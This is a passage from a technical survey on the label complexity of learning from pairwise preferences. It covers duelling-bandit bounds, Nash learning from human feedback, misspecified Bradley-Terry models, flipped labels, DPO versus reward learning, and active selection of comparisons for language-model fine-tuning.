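Each candidate policy implies a reward, and the bonus is proportional to the probability, under that reward, that the candidate's response beats the sampler's. Earlier algorithms, including XPO, based their bonuses on the estimated reward itself.

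At the end of the stage, the learner keeps one of the stage's policies at random. If the stage has n rounds and there are N candidate reward functions, the average win rate of this policy against the sampler falls short of the best policy's by at most order

√(d ln N/n),

apart from logarithms and a term for the penalty. The bound does not contain κ because it concerns win probabilities, which the labels measure directly.

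The next step is to convert win rates into rewards. For a given prompt, let a* be the best response, a the policy's response and b the sampler's. Chen and colleagues prove that if a is better than b by at most 1, then

r(a*) − r(a) ≤ 20 R_max [P(a* beats b) − P(a beats b)].

Under this condition, a beats b at most 73% of the time. If a* beats b at least 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by more than 0.05, and the right-hand side is larger than R_max, the most reward any response can lose. The same is true if a beats b less than 45% of the time, because a* wins at least half of its comparisons. In the remaining cases, the rewards of a* and a are both between 0.5 below and 1.5 above the reward of b. The slope of σ is at least 0.149 in this range, so the win rate falls by at least 0.149 times the loss in reward.

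If a is better than b by more than 1, the inequality can fail, but then the policy has improved on the sampler by more than 1. So on most prompts, each stage either brings the policy close to the best response or raises its reward by at least 1. After about R_max stages, the sampler is within 1 of the best response on nearly all prompts. A final stage against this sampler produces a nearly optimal policy.

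The learner can make progress in the early stages with rough estimates. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward 10 units above the sampler's and wins 99.995% of the time. A policy whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of that wins at least 94.995% of its comparisons, so its reward must be at least 2.9 units above the sampler's. The learner can reach this level without distinguishing a win rate of 99.995% from one of 99.988%.

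### The price of a polynomial bound

To reach a gap of ε with probability 1 − δ, SE-POPO needs

T = Õ(d R_max⁷ ln(N/δ)/ε²)

labels in total. The gap is the ordinary shortfall in reward, averaged over prompts, and it still shrinks as 1/√T. The theorem requires the penalty to become so weak that η grows faster than √n. It also requires that the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy be bounded.

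The seventh power arises because there are R_max stages, and the number of labels each one needs grows as R_max⁶. With n labels per stage, the sampler may fail to improve for a share of prompts of order R_max√(d ln N/n) in each stage. Over all the stages, these shares add up to R_max²√(d ln N/n), and each failure can lose as much as R_max. The gap is then of order R_max³√(d ln N/n), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of R_max⁶ d ln N/ε² labels per stage.

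For moderate rewards, R_max⁷ is larger than κ, the exponential factor in the number of labels APO needs. If R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and κ is about 22,000. This comparison leaves out the powers of S in APO's bound. The older duelling algorithms and REGIME need a number of labels proportional to κ², which is about 490 million at this value of R_max. R_max⁷ falls below κ once R_max exceeds about 21.5. At R_max = 30, R_max⁷ is about 22 billion and κ is about 10.7 trillion.

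The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the prompt and the two responses. Like the similar assumption behind AE-Borda, this generally fails when the reward is linear, unless every pair of responses has its own coordinate. For a pool of 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each, d would then be 45,000. The theorem still shows that the average gap for such a pool need not depend exponentially on the size of the rewards.

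In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a coefficient defined for any class of reward functions, but they do not bound how this coefficient grows with R_max. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that a similar standard coefficient necessarily grows with κ in the linear model. The extension therefore does not establish a polynomial bound for linear rewards.

### Evidence from language models

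To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO, using a reward model to label the response pairs. They compared drawing one response of each pair from the current policy with drawing it from the initial model. Between the second and third iterations, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87% to 91% when that response came from the current policy and from 87% to 89% when it came from the initial model. The average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the current policy and from −4.09 to −2.63 with the initial model. (The published table swaps the two final rewards, which contradicts both the text and the main results.) Win rates against the weak initial model therefore reflected little of the difference in quality, as the theory predicts.

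The evidence for SE-POPO itself is weaker. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3% after three iterations, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. The experiments also drew both responses from the latest policy, so they did not test the schedule of fixed samplers that the theorem covers.

### Choosing both actions together

In September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues removed κ from the leading term of the regret for duelling bandits with general reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, compares actions from a single fixed set, with no contexts. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum. For each pair of actions, ω(a,a') is the largest disagreement between any two of these functions about r(a) − r(a'). In each round, GINOP selects the pair that maximises

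r̂(a) + r̂(a') + ω(a,a'),

where r̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Suppose actions A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the uncertainty ω is 0.5 for A and B and 0.8 for the other two pairs. Comparing A with B scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, and comparing A with C scores 1.0 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8. Comparing A with itself scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, since an action has no uncertainty relative to itself. GINOP therefore compares A with B. If later labels reduce ω for A and B to 0.05, their score falls to 1.95 and GINOP compares A with itself. Both labels are then equally likely, but the round adds no regret if A is the best action.

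GINOP weighs reward and uncertainty for both actions in a single step, unlike MaxInP and CoLSTIM. For linear rewards, it measures uncertainty with a weighted design matrix like the one in APO.

The rule limits the regret of each round. Let a and a' be the selected actions and a* the best one. If the true reward is among the functions GINOP has kept, the loss of a' is at most

r̂(a*) − r̂(a') + ω(a*,a').

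GINOP chose the pair (a,a') over (a*,a'), so r̂(a*) + ω(a*,a') is at most r̂(a) + ω(a,a'). The loss of a' is therefore at most r̂(a) − r̂(a') + ω(a,a'). By the same argument, the loss of a is at most r̂(a') − r̂(a) + ω(a,a'). The estimated rewards cancel when we average the two bounds, so the regret of the round is at most ω(a,a').

### Why labels near the optimum are informative

Let ρ_t be the regret in round t, the average shortfall of the two selected actions. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the two rewards differ by at most 2ρ_t. A comparison can be lopsided only if at least one action is bad, so lopsided rounds have high regret. As the learner selects better actions, their rewards become nearly equal and the information in each label approaches its maximum of 1/4.

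To use this fact, Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that

1/4 ≤ σ'(Δ_t) + ρ_t/2,

where Δ_t is the reward difference in round t. Taking square roots, multiplying by 2ω_t and summing over all rounds gives

R_T ≤ 2 Σ √σ'(Δ_t) ω_t + √2 Σ √ρ_t ω_t.

The first sum weights each uncertainty by how informative the label is, and it grows as √T with no factor of κ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second part is at most √(2QR_T), where Q = Σ ω_t². Q contains κ but does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. Since √(2QR_T) is at most R_T/2 + Q, the regret is at most four times the first sum plus 2Q, and κ appears only in the 2Q term.

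### The locally sensitive eluder dimension

For general reward functions, the eluder dimension takes the place of the elliptic potential lemma. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a new version for binary labels. Given an accuracy ε, a new pair is independent of the earlier pairs if some reward function in the class meets two conditions:

- The KL divergences between the true label probabilities and those the function predicts add up to at most ε² over the earlier pairs.
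- On the new pair, σ'(Δ) times the squared error in the reward difference is more than ε², where Δ is the true difference.

The locally sensitive eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of the pairs before it. It appears only in the proof, so GINOP does not need to compute it.

The factor σ'(Δ) in the second condition keeps κ out of the dimension. Suppose the true difference for a pair is 10 and a candidate function gives 12. Each label adds only about 0.00005 to the total KL divergence, so with ε = 1 the candidate meets the first condition for about 19,000 labels. Without the factor σ'(Δ), its squared error of 4 would always exceed ε², and the pair could appear in the sequence about 19,000 times. With the factor, the squared error counts as only 0.00018, which is below ε².

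Bakhtiari and colleagues had tried another solution in 2025, calculating the dimension only over reward functions close to the true one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the number of rounds before the estimates get that close may grow in proportion to T. They also credit Kayal and colleagues with a 2025 algorithm that works in phases and removes κ for rewards defined by a kernel.

For linear rewards, the new dimension is of order d, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on S. The expected regret of GINOP is then

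Õ(d√T + κd³).

The leading term matches the lower bound of Li and colleagues. The power d³ may be an artefact of the general proof, because applying the elliptic potential lemma directly to the linear case appears to give κd². This calculation is not in the paper.

### How long the κ term lasts

Setting d√T equal to κd³ shows that the two terms balance at

T = κ²d⁴.

For S = 5 and d = 10, this is about 5 × 10¹² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Replacing κd³ with κd² would reduce it to about 5 × 10¹⁰. Both numbers are far beyond any labelling budget, so for rewards of this size κ still determines what the bound guarantees in practice.

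The bound becomes informative much sooner than that. With a single action set, recommending one of the selected actions at random gives an expected gap of

Õ(d/√T + κd³/T).

For S = 5 and d = 10, this bound falls below 10, the largest possible loss, after about 2.2 million comparisons. The older bound of κd/√T takes about 490 million. APO's bound of d√(κ/T) takes about 22,000, or 2.8 million if its factor of S^(3/2) is included, but APO is not designed to keep regret low while it learns.

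In simulations with 30 actions, 10 features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and the Thompson sampling algorithm of Li and colleagues. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to how GINOP accounts for the slope of σ. The theorem is too loose to predict this result, because κd³ is about 9,500 even for S = 1, while no learner's regret can exceed 4,000 in 2,000 rounds.

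### What the results refute

Das and colleagues made their conjecture because the gap measures reward, not the probability of winning. This reasoning is correct for a related problem in which people approve or reject one action at a time. If people almost always approve the best action, labels near the optimum carry little information about rewards. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, regret measured in reward is then of order d√(T/σ'), where σ' is the slope at the best action. In a duel, the learner can compare the best action with one nearly as good, and the slope is close to 1/4.

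GINOP's guarantee contradicts the conjectured limit when every context has the same actions, because the worst-context and average gaps are then equal. The random recommendation has a smaller gap than d√(κ/T) once T exceeds about κd⁴, which is 220 million for S = 5 and d = 10. At a billion comparisons, its bound is about 0.022, compared with 0.047 for the conjectured limit. Das and colleagues proved their lower bound of order d/√T with an example that has the same actions in every context, so their example cannot give a lower bound with an extra factor of √κ when T is this large.

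GINOP's theorem does not cover actions that vary between contexts, and SE-POPO's bound covers only the average gap. For a finite pool, however, a simple argument that none of these papers makes refutes the conjecture for the worst context too. Suppose the pool contains L pairs. The learner first has each pair labeled about 38 ln(2L/δ) times. If one action wins more than 61.6% of a pair's labels, the learner settles the pair in favor of that action. With probability 1 − δ, each settled pair has the right winner, and the rewards in every other pair differ by less than 1.

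The learner uses its remaining comparisons on an optimal design for the unsettled pairs. Every label now carries at least 0.196 units of information, so the largest error ε in the estimated reward differences for these pairs is of order d/√T, with no factor of κ. In each context, the learner picks an action that loses no settled comparison and trails no unsettled opponent by more than ε in estimated reward. The best action meets both conditions, so such an action always exists, and any action that meets them has a loss of at most 2ε.

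For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the first step takes about 400,000 labels, regardless of κ. The conjecture remains open for pools with too many pairs to screen, which include most pools of language model responses.

The factor √κ is unavoidable if the learner cannot label the pairs of responses it will have to choose between. Suppose the labelled responses differ by one unit of either accuracy or politeness, and each unit adds about 10 to the reward. A new prompt offers a choice between one more unit of accuracy and one more unit of politeness. The learner must infer a small difference between two weights from labels that almost always favour the response with the extra unit. With 10,000 labels split equally between the two kinds of pair, the standard error of this difference is 2√(κ/T), or about 3. It would be 0.02 if the same number of labels compared the two new responses directly.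 This problem arises when a developer has a fixed dataset, or when a policy receives prompts unlike any in the labelled pool.

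## 2024 to 2026: what the bounds become when the preference model is wrong

Nearly all the bounds so far assume that every action has a hidden reward, that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real labels may violate each of these assumptions. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. That figure alone does not refute the model, because under Bradley-Terry even a learner who knows two rewards exactly predicts the label correctly only 73% of the time when they differ by 1.

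### Win rates instead of rewards

Das and colleagues give a second algorithm, APO-Gen, that does not use rewards. The learner has a class of functions f, where f(x,a,a') is the probability that a beats a' in context x. The class must contain the true function f*, and every context must have a Condorcet winner a*(x), an action that beats each other action with probability at least 1/2.

Without rewards, the gap has to measure win probability:

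worst-context gap = max over x of f*(x, a*(x), π(x)) − 1/2.

If the best action would beat the policy's choice 55% of the time, the gap is 0.05. Under Bradley-Terry, this corresponds to a reward loss of about 0.2. The gap cannot exceed 0.5, so it is almost the same for a loss of 5 units of reward (0.493) as for a loss of 10 (0.49995).

In each round, APO-Gen fits f by least squares and keeps every function whose predictions on the labelled comparisons are close to those of the fit. The uncertainty b of a pair is the largest difference between any two of these functions' predictions for it. The algorithm then discards every action whose estimated win rate against some remaining action is more than b below 1/2. It requests a label for the most uncertain pair of remaining actions across all contexts. After T labels, the policy picks any remaining action.

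Suppose action a is never discarded. In every round, its estimated win rate against a* was at least 1/2 − b. The estimate is off by at most b, so a truly beats a* at least 1/2 − 2b of the time. As in the proof for APO, this pair was never more uncertain than the labelled one, so averaging over the rounds gives

gap ≤ (2/T) Σ bₜ = Õ(√(d_E ln N/T)).

Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, and d_E is the eluder dimension.

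The rate is still 1/√T, but generality is expensive. For linear rewards and Bradley-Terry labels, ln N is about d and d_E is about κ²d, so the bound becomes κd/√T, a factor of √κ worse than APO's. With S = 5 and 10 features, it falls below 0.5 only after about 190 billion comparisons. If the class allows any win rate for each of L pairs, both ln N and d_E are of order L, and the bound is L/√T. For 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each, L is 45,000, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 200 billion labels. Labelling every pair equally often achieves the same gap with about 130 million, by a standard inequality for averages. (These figures are not in the paper and ignore constants and logarithms in the bounds for APO-Gen.)

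APO-Gen can handle cycles among the inferior actions but not among the best ones. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each action clearly loses to another, and the rule discards all three.

### When no action is best

Ye and colleagues cite evidence that individual people's choices can be cyclic. In that case "the best action" has no meaning, and the learner needs a different target. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their response is preferred to the other's. At an equilibrium, neither player can raise their payoff by changing only their own policy. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and that policy wins at least half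 the time against every opponent.

In the cycle above, the Nash policy picks each action a third of the time. Against A, for example, it wins half the time when it picks A, a third of the time when it picks B and two thirds of the time when it picks C, which averages to one half. A policy that always picks A loses to C two thirds of the time. If one action beats all the others, the Nash policy always picks it.

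The same work adds a penalty for departing from the initial policy and proves that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the current policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. The successive policies converge to the equilibrium, so the developer can use the last one without averaging over earlier ones. This result covers computing the equilibrium when the win probabilities are known.

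Ye and colleagues bound how many labels it takes to learn the win probabilities. They define the payoff of π against π' as

J(π,π') = P(π beats π') − (1/η) KL(π, π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π', π_ref).

The payoff at the equilibrium is 1/2. A policy's gap is 1/2 minus its payoff against the opponent that does best against it. If η is so large that the penalty hardly matters, a policy with a gap of 0.05 wins at least 45% of the time against any other policy.

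For a fixed dataset, their learner keeps every preference function close to the maximum-likelihood fit. It scores each policy by its lowest payoff over all opponents and all these functions, and picks the policy with the highest score. With N candidate functions, the gap is with probability 1 − δ at most

4√(2 ln(N/δ)) · √(C/T).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over candidates and opponents, of a candidate's squared error on comparisons between the Nash policy and an opponent to its average squared error on the labelled pairs. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 32,000 comparisons if C = 1 and 3.2 million if C = 100.

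This coverage condition requires the data to cover the Nash policy against every opponent, which is stricter than the condition for rewards, where the data needs to cover only the best policy. If no label involves response D, some candidate function may predict that D beats the Nash policy, and the pessimistic learner then underrates the Nash policy.

Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed datasets for language models satisfy the condition. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion. This large divergence does not prove that the condition fails, because C also depends on the class of preference functions. If the candidate functions share a few features, labels on one model's responses can still determine the win rates of another model's responses.

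A learner that collects new labels can avoid the condition. In each round, Ye and colleagues' online algorithm computes the Nash policy for its current estimate and finds the opponent whose result against it is most uncertain. It then requests labels for m pairs of responses, one from each policy. After M rounds, where M is about twice a version of the eluder dimension, at least one of the Nash policies has a gap below ε if

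m = 18M ln(2MN/δ)/ε².

For M = 20, N = 1,000, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, this is about 490,000 comparisons per round and 9.8 million in total. Identifying the good policy among the 20 takes further labels. The total grows as 1/ε², so the gap again shrinks as 1/√T.

Their experiments give only limited reason to abandon Bradley-Terry. A model that reads both responses and predicts the winner was 94.8% accurate on reasoning tasks, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. The two were about equal on chat. Reading two solutions side by side may make errors easier to spot, which would help even if preferences had no cycles. A policy trained online with their method won 78% of comparisons against one trained on a fixed dataset, as judged by the model that had supplied the labels. Since they tested no online method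 based on Bradley-Terry, the improvement could come entirely from the new data collected during online training.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Most developers fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not it is correct. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what the fitted model recovers when it is wrong.

They first show when the model is exactly right. Suppose that for each prompt, a dataset's winning responses come from one distribution p₊ and its losing responses independently from another, p₋. The win probabilities then follow Bradley-Terry with the reward

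r(x,a) = ln[p₊(a|x)/p₋(a|x)].

For example, if A makes up 50% of winners and 20% of losers, and B makes up 30% of each, then A beats B in 15% of all comparisons (0.5 × 0.3) and B beats A in 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so A wins 71% of the comparisons between them. The formula gives a reward difference of ln 2.5, or 0.92, and σ(0.92) is also 71%. Conversely, any win probabilities that follow Bradley-Terry could have come from a dataset with independent winners and losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which someone wrote the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then not independent.

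A reward that fits the comparisons perfectly can still measure something other than quality. If a developer takes all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one, the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when Bradley-Terry is wrong, minimising the log-loss still minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

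In the cycle of A, B and C, how often the developer has each pair compared decides which response the policy gives, even with unlimited labels (the calculation is not in the paper). If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal. If A-B and B-C are each ten times as common as C-A, the fit ranks A first and C last, with rewards 1.03 apart. It predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, although C beats A two thirds of the time. If C-A and B-C are the common pairs instead, B comes first.

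In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry win probabilities without changing the reward that best fits them. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted reward approached the same target with both sets. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the original set, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the altered one.

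### Connectivity

Even when the preference model is right, a learner can learn much more from some sets of pairs than from others. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For two candidate reward functions, they compute the mean squared disagreement about the reward differences of the labelled pairs. They divide this by the within-prompt variance of the gap between the two functions, measured on the responses where the reward will be used. The connectivity λ is the smallest such ratio for any two candidates. It is zero if two candidates agree on the reward difference of every labelled pair but disagree on others that matter, which can happen if people compare A only with B and C only with D.

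When each response has its own reward, λ depends on the graph that links the compared pairs. For 100 equally important responses, λ is about 2 if people compare every pair equally often, but about 0.001 if they compare each response only with its neighbours in a chain, because errors build up along the chain. (These values follow from the definition and are not in the paper.) For linear rewards, λ corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix divided by T, so it measures how well the comparisons cover the worst-covered direction.

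If the class contains the true reward, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most of order

(1/λ)(complexity of the class + √(ln(2/δ)/T)),

with a factor that depends on the reward bound. The complexity term usually shrinks as 1/√T. The error itself is then only guaranteed to shrink as T^(−1/4), more slowly than the 1/√T that Zhu and colleagues proved for linear rewards. The theorem covers any bounded class, including neural networks, but it limits the error of the reward and not the gap of the policy. A companion result bounds the share of pairs that the learner orders correctly. This share rises with λ and with the margin, the reward difference between the two responses in a pair.

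Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on four public datasets. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then evaluated all four rewards on prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
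| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced a better reward than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with only a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, did slightly better than HH-RLHF.

### Rewards outside the class

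Now suppose that labels follow Bradley-Terry but no function in the learner's class equals the true reward r. Let r̃ be the closest one, with an error of at most ε on every action. Writing r(π) for the average reward of a policy, the gap of the learned policy π̂ is at most

[r̃(π*) − r̃(π̂)] + 2ε.

The bracketed term shrinks as T grows if the learner's estimate approaches r̃, but the 2ε term does not. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this form for linear rewards, with a first term of order √(d/T). If ε is 0.05, the guarantee never falls below 0.1, however large T is.

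The floor can be much higher than 2ε, because maximum likelihood need not approach r̃. Take one feature and three actions with feature values 0, 0.1 and 1 and true rewards 0.1, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives an error of at most 0.1, so 2ε is 0.2. But suppose people compare only the first two actions. The first is better by 0.1, so the fitted weight approaches −1. This weight predicts the labels perfectly, yet it makes the policy pick the first action and lose 0.9. An error on closely spaced actions becomes ten times as large when the learner extrapolates to an action ten times as far away, so the true floor depends on coverage as well as on ε. (This example is not in the paper, whose bound leaves out the effect.)

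Errors that are the same for all responses to a prompt do no harm, because comparison labels depend only on differences. *Pointwise or Pairwise* studies learners that receive numerical scores and fit either the scores or the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the scores contain an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, the error bound for fitting scores has a floor that the bound for fitting differences lacks. With linear rewards, fitting differences can still be worse when this term is small, because features may vary too little across responses to the same prompt to give precise estimates.

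### Reward learning and DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. Nika and colleagues compare it with ordinary reward learning. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to e^(θᵀψ(x,a)), where ψ has d_P features. Leaving out coverage and κ, they bound the average gap in reward by terms of order

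reward learning: √(d_R/T) + L/η
DPO: ηd_P/T + L/η,

where L is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

For a fixed η, the part of DPO's bound that depends on T shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/T. Zhao and colleagues proved the same rate for reward learning with a penalty, so it does not come from skipping the reward model. As before, the L/η term shrinks only if η grows. The best η is here of order √(T/d_P), which gives a gap of order √(d_P/T).

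The two methods then differ only in the number of features. Nika and colleagues expect the reward to need fewer features than the policy in tasks with many steps. If a robot's reward depended on 10 features of its route while its best move depended on 1,000 features of its surroundings, DPO would need about 100 times as many labels.

DPO appears to do better when the true reward is outside the class. Reward learning keeps the floor of 2ε. For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace it with the smaller of 2ε and a term of order

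(1/η) KL(π_θ, π*),

where π* is now the best policy under the penalised objective and π_θ is the best approximation to it in the learner's policy class. They argue that this term vanishes if η grows as √T and the divergence stays bounded.

The divergence KL(π_θ, π*) often grows without bound as η increases. As the analysis of penalised objectives showed, (1/η) KL(π_θ, π*) is exactly the regularised gap of π_θ. If every policy in the class falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 units, this gap cannot fall below about 0.1 as η grows, so the divergence must be at least about 0.1η. The gap can approach zero only if the class contains nearly optimal policies.

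In their main text, Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π*. If it also contains the reference policy, the formula for π* implies that the true reward is linear in the policy's features ψ, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. A reward model that used ψ would then have no floor either, so DPO's advantage in this comparison comes from better features.

### Flipped labels

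Labellers also make mistakes. Suppose each label is flipped with probability p < 1/2, regardless of the pair. If a beats a' with probability f, the recorded label favours a with probability

p + (1 − 2p)f.

This is above one half exactly when f is, so the Condorcet winner stays the same. APO-Gen's guarantee applies to the recorded labels if the learner's class contains their win probabilities. Flipping shrinks every lead by a factor of 1 − 2p, so dividing by this factor gives a bound for the true preferences:

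gap = Õ(√(d_E ln N/T)/(1 − 2p)).

For the same guarantee, the learner needs 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are flipped, 4 times as many if 25% are, and 25 times as many if 40% are. Das and colleagues do not make this calculation.

A learner that ignores the flips and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can fall short of the best policy by an amount that more comparisons don't reduce to zero. Suppose one unit of accuracy adds 5 to the true reward, one unit of politeness adds 1, and people compare responses that differ by one unit of one or the other. With 10% of labels flipped, the more accurate response wins 89% of its comparisons instead of 99.3%, and the fitted weights are 2.14 for accuracy and 0.78 for politeness. A new prompt offers a choice between one more unit of accuracy and four more units of politeness. The true rewards are 5 and 4, but the fitted rewards are 2.14 and 3.10, so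 the policy chooses politeness however many labels it trains on. A learner that knows the flip probability p can avoid this by fitting p + (1 − 2p)σ(zᵀθ) instead.

Flipped labels reduce information the most when one response is much better than the other. If the two responses have equal reward, flipping 10% of labels reduces the information per label by 36%. If their rewards differ by 5, the same flip rate reduces it by a factor of 22, because most of the labels favoring the worse response are then mistakes.

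None of this covers labelling mistakes that depend on the responses. If labellers tend to favour longer answers, that bias becomes part of the win probabilities, and a learner with more data reproduces it more accurately.

### Annotators who disagree

Disagreement between people can produce cycles even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators strongly prefer A to B and B to C, a third prefer B to C and C to A, and a third prefer C to A and A to B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is the same cycle as before. No single reward function describes this population, although each group's preferences fit one.

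Ye and colleagues' theorem allows any win probabilities, so it also covers annotators who disagree. If a randomly drawn annotator supplies each label, P is the average preference of the population. The bound of 4√(2 ln(N/δ)) · √(C/T) then holds for the Nash policy of that average, and it shrinks with T at the same rate whether or not annotators agree.

The labels must be independent, however, and a few annotators usually supply many labels each. If 60% of the population prefers A to B and everyone has a fixed opinion, the share of ten annotators who prefer A has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and asking the same ten people again does not reduce it. With 1,000 annotators, the standard error is 1.5 points.

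A policy with a small gap can also serve a minority poorly. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A. Its gap is zero, but 40% of people always get the response they like less.

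## 2024 to 2026: experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

In theory, choosing which comparisons to label can save many labels if random comparisons rarely measure some direction that matters. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such savings in language models. Some methods needed only a fraction of the labels that random selection did, but a 2026 study on newer models found no consistent advantage.

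### APO in practice

Das and colleagues tested a simplified version of APO, their algorithm that selects the most uncertain comparison for labeling. The simplified version chooses from a pool of prompts that already have two responses each. It requests labels in batches and measures uncertainty with the unweighted design matrix. After each batch it updates its reward estimate by gradient descent, and at the end it keeps the latest estimate instead of averaging them all.

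The practical algorithm departs furthest from the theory in its final step. The analysed algorithm returns the greedy policy, whereas the practical one uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model to maximize estimated reward minus a KL penalty. A fixed penalty can leave a shortfall in reward that remains however large T is, so the bound of order d√(κ/T) does not cover the policies in these experiments.

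### Film reviews with GPT-2

In the first test, GPT-2, a 2019 model, had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, instead of people, labeled the pairs, marking as preferred the response it rated more likely to be positive. Das and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing.

A reward model trained on the 5% of the data that APO selected ordered the test pairs more accurately than one trained on a random 40%. If the percentages refer to the 8,000 training pairs, that is 400 labels against 3,200. Das and colleagues then trained policies on the reward models, using 10% of the data for APO and 40% for random selection. With the classifier as judge, the policies had these win rates against the starting model:

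| Selection method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| APO | 72% |
| AE-DPO, a version of Mehta and colleagues' AE-Borda | 62% |
| APL, a 2024 heuristic by Muldrew and colleagues | 56% |
| Random | 54% |

The classifier always prefers the same response in a given pair, so a single label settles which one is better. The Bradley-Terry model assumes noisy labels, and this noise produces the 1/√T rate for a single pair. The test therefore leaves out the main difficulty in the theory.

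### Dialogue with Gemma-2b

For the second test, Das and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and Gemma-2b, a model from 2024 with 2 billion parameters. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Their training pool had 4,500 pairs with a difference between −1 and 1, 2,500 between 1 and 3, and 1,000 above 3.

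According to the 2024 version of the paper, the first group made up about 43% of the original data but 56% of the pool. Das and colleagues write that random sampling is more likely to hurt performance in such a pool, so they built the test to favour careful selection.

APO's reward models were again more accurate than those trained on random pairs. The final policy trained with APO won 55% of comparisons against the starting model, while the one trained on random pairs won 40%. Training on random pairs seems to have made the model worse, and much of APO's lead may come from avoiding this. In the 2024 version, APO's policy won 60% of direct comparisons with the random-pair policy on both the film reviews and the dialogue.

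### Skipping the labels a model can predict

Ji and colleagues adapted their threshold rule to DPO. Their practical algorithm, ADPO, uses the reward difference that the current language model implies for a pair. If the difference is small, ADPO requests a label. If it is large, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and results show that this is the intended rule.)

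The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The score is the average over six standard benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, intermediate checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
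| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored higher than full DPO with about half the labels. However, ordinary DPO scored almost as well with 35,700 labels as with 62,000, so most of the reduction in labels was possible without choosing which comparisons to label. Without pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions used as labels), ADPO scored slightly lower than the 35,700-label DPO checkpoint, even though it used more labels. The gain therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels and not from the choice of comparisons.

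ADPO's higher average comes from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, on which it scored 3.64 points above full DPO. On the other five benchmarks its average was 0.31 points lower, with losses of 1.21 on mathematics problems and 1.33 on a broad knowledge test. Lowering the threshold cut the number of labels to 16,000 and the score to 58.12, while raising it increased the number of labels to 43,000 but gave a score of 58.80. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical analysis does not apply directly to ADPO.

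### ActiveDPO

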